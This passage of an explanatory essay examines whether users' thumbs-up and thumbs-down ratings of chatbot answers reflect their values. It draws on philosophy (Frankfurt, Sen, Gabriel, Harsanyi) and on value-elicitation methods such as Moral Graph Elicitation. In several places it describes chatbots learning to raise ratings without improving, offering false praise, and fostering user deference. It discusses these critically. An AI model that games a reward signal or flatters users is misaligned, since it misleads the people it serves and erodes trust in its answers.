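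Companies can also use ratings without training directly on them, for example to block a new version that users like much less. This makes a chatbot less likely to learn ways to raise its ratings without improving. It helps less if a company keeps picking the best-rated of many candidates, as OpenAI did when it chose HH, because that also favours whatever raises ratings. Using ratings to reject a version is safer than using them to overrule testers who think something is wrong with it.

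Some differences between users can be handled with individual settings instead of a shared reward. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group of users begged OpenAI to keep GPT-4o because of its warmth. With its newer models, OpenAI lets people choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm. Someone who wants a chattier assistant can then have one without her ratings making everyone else's chattier, though a warmth setting doesn't prevent false praise.

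*CharacterFlywheel* describes a limited role for ratings, adopted after an experiment with one version failed. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up had agreed well with the main reward model about which versions were better, but the developers judged these predictions too easy to exploit as a direct target. They now use them as additional scores for ranking several chatbot answers to the same message. This removes some of the known biases. If a reward model gives every romantic conversation a bonus, all the candidate answers in that conversation get it, and their order doesn't change. An answer that says goodbye too early still has an unfair advantage, but the other scores can outweigh it.

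## Whether ratings can stand for users' values

A company can use ratings to rank several answers to the same message without claiming to know anything about its users' values. The claim that ratings express those values is much stronger. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on something that neither benefits her nor reflects what she values. Some clicks surely do reflect users' values, but using ratings to stand for those values requires further assumptions.

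### Five steps from a click to everyone's values

Inferring users' values from their clicks takes five steps, and each step needs its own assumption. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of how each could fail when the café owner clicks thumbs-down on the warning about her rent.

| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From a click to a reaction | She clicked because of what this answer said | She was angry about the long wait |
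| From a reaction to a preference between answers | She would have liked the company's alternative better | She would have disliked praise too, and wanted figures for a cheaper street |
| From a preference to considered endorsement | She would keep the preference after learning the consequences and thinking about it | A year later she is grateful for the warning |
| From endorsement to values | She endorses the answer because of a principle that she applies elsewhere | She is glad to have kept her savings, but still dislikes frank advice |
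| From raters to everyone | People who don't rate, and others whom the chatbot affects, have similar values | Her business partner, who never uses chatbots, wanted a frank answer |

If each of the first four assumptions held for 90% of clicks, and the failures were unrelated, all four would hold for only about two-thirds of clicks.

A thumbs-down on one answer doesn't show which other answer the user would have liked. Even when ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, her choice may depend on what else is on offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest, Erna, who can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing. She politely takes nothing. If the bowl also held an orange, she would take the apple, although she likes apples no more than before. Similarly, a user might pick a mild review of her work over a harsh one, then switch to the harsh one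 if a third, gushing review made her wonder what the mild one had left out.

### Different values, identical clicks

Suppose Ruth values honesty but can't bear criticism today, while Dana doesn't care about honesty and just enjoys praise. Each asks a chatbot about a short story she has written, gets accurate criticism, and clicks thumbs-down.

We can score each woman's reaction with invented numbers by adding the value she puts on honesty, if she believes the answer is honest, to the value she puts on the praise or criticism in it. For Ruth, honesty is worth 3, praise 0 and criticism −5. For Dana, honesty is worth 0, praise 3 and criticism −2.

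| Answer | Ruth's reaction | Dana's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Praise she believes | 3 | 3 |
| Criticism she believes | −2 | −2 |
| Praise she knows is false | 0 | 3 |
| Criticism she knows is false | −5 | −2 |

If users usually believe what the chatbot tells them about their work, nearly all the company's ratings will come from cases where Ruth and Dana react identically. A million more ratings of the same kind would measure the 3 and the −2 more precisely, but the company still couldn't tell the two women apart. If it trained the chatbot to praise every story, Dana would get what she wants. Ruth wouldn't, but she would click thumbs-up just as often until she found out that the chatbot praised every story.

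To test whether ratings reflect how much users value honesty, a company could have its chatbot praise a paragraph that the user had called terrible, and see who still clicked thumbs-up. But it would first have to suspect that honesty was what it needed to test. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about integrity. To find out whether a person has integrity, someone must ask about particular conflicts, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, and must already understand integrity to know which conflicts to ask about.

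Ratings from other days might help too, since Ruth may welcome criticism when she is in a better mood, but only if the company can still link them to her.

This is an example of a general problem that researchers call degeneracy, in which many different goals could make the same observed behaviour the best thing to do (Gabriel 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues 2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, or her only aim may be to buy exactly that many of each, in that order. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The paper cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that doing so can't even rule out that people are trying to get what they like least.

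People infer one another's values from behaviour every day, but only because they assume a good deal about what human beings are like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building one such assumption into AI systems: that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what they want than a hasty one. This assumption would rule out strange explanations of behaviour, but it would not separate Ruth from Dana, who are both ordinary people. It would also give little weight to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicked after two seconds.

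### The case for trusting ratings

Users know what they want an answer for. A teacher who asks for a simple account of photosynthesis may need it for six-year-olds, and an annotator who marks the answer down for leaving out chlorophyll has misunderstood the task. Replacing users' ratings with those of annotators, who apply the company's criteria, still involves value judgements and gives the company more say in them.

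Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that meeting set criteria is the right aim. A good assistant should meet the standards of its role, as a good doctor does, and a rating is only evidence of whether it has. A hospital can learn something important from a patient's complaint that her doctor was cold, but the complaint doesn't settle how doctors should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, though, that a company shouldn't write an assistant's standards alone, and they want the people a system affects to negotiate them.

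Another argument for ratings is that ignoring them is paternalistic, because the company overrides users' wishes for their own good. If a user says she likes warm, admiring answers, the company needs a good reason to claim that a wiser version of her wouldn't. Sharma and colleagues found above-average ratings for Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs or choices, but they share part of this concern. They argue that an AI may disempower a user by replacing her value judgements with its own, even if this is meant to help her.

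The charge of paternalism is strongest when the user has asked for something. If she tells the chatbot to be gentle and it is blunt for her own good, it overrides her wishes. But a thumbs-up isn't a request, and the company has to choose a default manner for its chatbot anyway. If the company trains on her click, the click will also affect the answers other people get. And if the company concludes from her clicks that she values admiration, it is also deciding on her behalf what she values.

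Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". In some conversations, users called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. The researchers don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which another person has authority. Someone worn out by decisions may care more about peace of mind than about choosing her own dinner. If she gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that just tells her what to cook, the rating fits her values.

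Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering when it distorts a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and they worry most when this happens without informed consent or safeguards. A rating doesn't show whether any of this applies, because a user who deliberately delegated her decisions and one who slid into the habit and hates it may both click thumbs-up.

### Wanting something and wanting to want it

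The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the difference between those two users in 1971. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because the person wants that desire to move her to act. An addict may crave a drug and also want the craving not to move him to take it.

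A user can love a chatbot's flattery and wish that she didn't. If she clicks thumbs-up, the company has a record of the desire she acted on. It would have the same record if she were what Frankfurt called a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of her desires moves her.

Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't show which desire should prevail. A user may wish she needed less praise only because a friend called her vain. This is a serious problem for a company that plans to ask people what they wish they wanted and treat the answers as their true values. But it doesn't justify relying on ratings instead, because it gives no reason to favor the desire for praise either.

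In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen criticised his fellow economists for expecting a single ranking of options to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks she should do and describe what she actually chooses (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). The café owner clicks thumbs-down on the warning about her rent because it spoils her afternoon, even though it serves her interests and fits her belief that advisers should be frank.

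Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) also contrasts sympathy with commitment. A person acts from sympathy when she helps a stranger because his pain upsets her, so helping makes her feel better too, and from commitment when she helps because she thinks it's right, even if she gains nothing. Users can also rate from commitment. A woman might find a chatbot's cruel joke about her boss very funny and still click thumbs-down because she thinks it shouldn't make such jokes. Her click expresses her values better than her enjoyment, but the company records the same thumbs-down it would record from a user who didn't get the joke.

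To make room for moral judgements, Sen proposed that people rank whole preference rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes this as an attempt to formalise commitment. The woman could compare her ranking of jokes by how much they make her laugh with the ranking she would have if she were kinder, and judge the second to be better, but she can't express that judgement with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

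According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists treat preferences as patterns in what people choose, not as mental states that cause the choices. A company could likewise say that users "prefer" a version only in the sense that they give it more thumbs-up. This is consistent, but the company would then have to give up the claim that ratings show what users value.

### Preferences, interests and values

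If clicks aren't enough, a company needs some other goal for its AI system. Gabriel compares several possible goals and finds problems with each.

| Goal | The system does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests she prefers | People sometimes prefer things that harm themselves or others |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to do harm |
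| Interests | What is objectively best for her | What benefits her may wrong somebody else, as theft does |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society sees it | People disagree about morality, and somebody has to choose whose beliefs count |

"Values" has a more moral sense here than in Sharma and colleagues' definition, which would include the café owner's wish to answer to nobody.

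Gabriel also warns that people adapt their preferences to what they think they can get, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little. A user who has always got clumsy chatbot answers in her own language might give a thumbs-up to one that is merely readable. If English speakers are used to better answers and rate more harshly, the company could conclude that it serves speakers of the other language well enough.

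Revealed preferences also do not cover situations that people rarely face. Thousands of ratings of recipes and emails would be a poor guide to how a user wants the chatbot to behave in a medical emergency.

Gabriel's more basic objection is that no record of what people choose can establish what they ought to choose, because they could be mistaken. But he accepts that in practice developers can only align AI with people's beliefs about value. Developers need evidence of those beliefs, and ratings could still be part of that evidence.

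Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why that evidence is hard to extend from one situation to another. In their model, people construct preferences from their values in three stages. They evaluate each option by several standards, weigh those standards against one another in a way that depends on the situation, and then decide. A user who values both kindness and thoroughness might want only gentle comments on a eulogy the night before the funeral, and every possible criticism of a job application the next week. Her values haven't changed, but she would give opposite ratings to equally blunt answers. A reward model that had learned from the eulogy that she dislikes bluntness would serve her badly on the job application.

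Sometimes people can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the two, yet not find them equally good. If a chatbot showed her an answer in favour of each and asked which she preferred, her click would record a preference she didn't have.

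Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace bare preferences with models they call thick models of value, which would record why someone holds a value and how it relates to their other values. They note that when a person puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices that people make out of addiction or ignorance. But deciding which choices to leave out requires a judgment about what is good for people.

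A thick model has explicit rules about what can count as a value. One rule might require that the person cares about the thing as part of living well, not just as a means to something else. Another might require that the value came from a real situation in which she had to make a moral choice. Edelman and colleagues compare such rules to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say.

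Someone who trusts ratings could object that this replaces the user's judgement with a philosopher's. The comparison with grammar is also a little too generous. Edelman and colleagues exclude "acquiring wealth", for example, because it is only a means, so they would overrule a user who sincerely wants to be rich for its own sake. They reply that every way of finding out what people want, including one that only counts preferences, rests on some theory of value, and that it is better to admit this. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks clicks are neutral, but it doesn't show that their own rules are right. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

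### Frequent raters, silent users and people without a button

Even if each rating expressed a value, the company would have to combine many people's values. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Ten of them rate 50 answers each, 100 rate one answer each, and 890 never rate. Eight of the ten frequent raters always favour a chattier style, as do 30 of the occasional raters. The chattier style gets 430 of the 600 ratings, or 72%, but only 38 of the 110 people who rated favour it, or 35%. The company could correct this by giving each rater one vote, if it knows which ratings came from the same person, but it still wouldn't know which style the other 890 users prefer.

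The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of adding up preferences. Suppose that everyone's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that an AI system obeys the axioms too and prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, where U₁ is how good an outcome is for the first person and w₁ is the weight she gets:

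U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi proposed making them equal, reasoning that a fair judge would choose as if she had the same chance of being anyone. Counting thumbs gives a person who rates 50 answers 50 times the weight of a person who rates one, and gives users who never rate no weight at all. To compute the sum, the company must also compare how much an outcome matters to different people, and thumbs don't record that.

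Ratings also give zero weight to people who are affected by the chatbot but don't use it. If a user sends her sister an angry letter that the chatbot drafted, the user can click thumbs-up, but her sister can't rate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories. The answers are good evidence of what those users would enjoy, but they don't settle whether the company should offer it, because the copyright holders have a claim too.

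Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto in that case. For harmful content, a company could give more weight to the people most at risk, who may also know more about the harm. In cases of serious disagreement, it could follow the person who objects most strongly. That would protect a small group that the majority ignores, but it could let one person who objects to any mention of contraception block useful medical answers. Someone still has to decide whose objections count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on rules for a particular kind of system more easily than on a way to rank everyone's preferences. That is plausible, though people can disagree bitterly about such rules too.

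### Judging answers without discussing purposes

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's rating controls also narrow what people give opinions about. Only users can rate, and each judges a single answer, with nowhere in the interface to discuss it with others. A teacher can use the thumbs-down button to mark down a bad essay plan, but not to question whether a chatbot should be planning her pupils' essays at all.

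When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it held a contest for written reports of risks and harms, with prizes of $500 in credits. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how the company gradually moved from such open-ended requests to comment windows and then to simple buttons, whose output is much easier to use in training. They conclude that OpenAI began by seeking varied and substantial criticism and ended up with feedback that fit its existing methods.

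Their survey provides some support, since people who wrote comments ranked social and ethical concerns last among their listed reasons. But they could have typed an ethical objection into the comment window, so perhaps they cared more about whether ChatGPT worked. OpenAI could find out by asking a random sample of users whether the chatbot should help with a certain kind of task and comparing their replies with ordinary comments.

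Users do discuss such questions on Reddit and OpenAI's own forum. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that it is unclear whether these discussions influence how the company develops its models, whereas it already has a use for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Asking people about their values

A company that wants to know people's values can ask about them. *Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman and colleagues, describes one method in detail, Moral Graph Elicitation. Oliver Klingefjord developed the method with others and co-wrote the paper, so its assessment isn't independent.

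The participants considered how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks for help. In an interview, a language model asked each participant to reflect on what they would pay attention to in choosing a good reply. Some began with a position, for example that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because of what the Bible says. After reflection, they spoke of giving her opportunities to consult trusted mentors with more life experience, or helping her connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The researchers recorded these considerations, not the original positions, as the participants' values.

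In the next stage, participants compared pairs of values, judging whether a person would become wiser in a particular situation by following one instead of the other. The researchers combined these judgements into a network, the moral graph, and calculated which values participants considered wisest in each situation. A developer could then use those values to write or select the chatbot's replies, though that isn't part of the method.

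In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won, which is impressive for a question about abortion. But people can find a process fair even if it misdescribes their values. When a participant quoted the Bible, the interviewer may have uncovered what lay behind the quotation, or it may have led her to swap a firm religious conviction for something more agreeable. To check, researchers could interview the same people again with a different interviewer, or ask them a month later whether they still recognised the values as theirs.

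In group deliberation, by contrast, participants hear one another's reasons and may change their minds. It can also include people who don't use the product. Cooper and Zafiroglu list several experiments, including Meta's community forums on rules for generative AI and a Google project called STELA, which held discussions with historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Anthropic had members of the public help draft principles for Claude. One result was "The AI should be fun", which Edelman and colleagues consider too vague to apply.

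Cooper and Zafiroglu see limits to deliberation too. In most of these projects, the organizers assume that participants can and should reach a consensus, which suits a company that wants to proceed with selling its product. They also mostly ask how a finished model should respond, not whether the company should have built it. The results describe what people think after a discussion that most users never had.

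Interviews cost far more than clicks, though not necessarily much for a large company. Cooper and Zafiroglu paid their recruited participants £9 an hour. At that rate, payments would total £3,000 for 20-minute interviews with 1,000 people and £14,400 for an eight-hour meeting of 200 people. Recruitment, moderators and analysis would add to both, possibly by much more than the payments. A bigger drawback is that an interview covers only a few of the millions of situations users bring to a chatbot. Participants must also give up their time and reveal their views on subjects such as abortion, and the people willing to do so may differ from other users as much as keen raters do.

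People can also give a flattering account of themselves. Ruth and Dana would probably both tell an interviewer that they value honesty, because most people think they should. Dana would find it harder to give a stock answer if the interviewer asked about the last time she found out that a friend had praised her falsely. The company could then offer both women a setting for blunt criticism and see who turned it on and kept it on after the first bad review.
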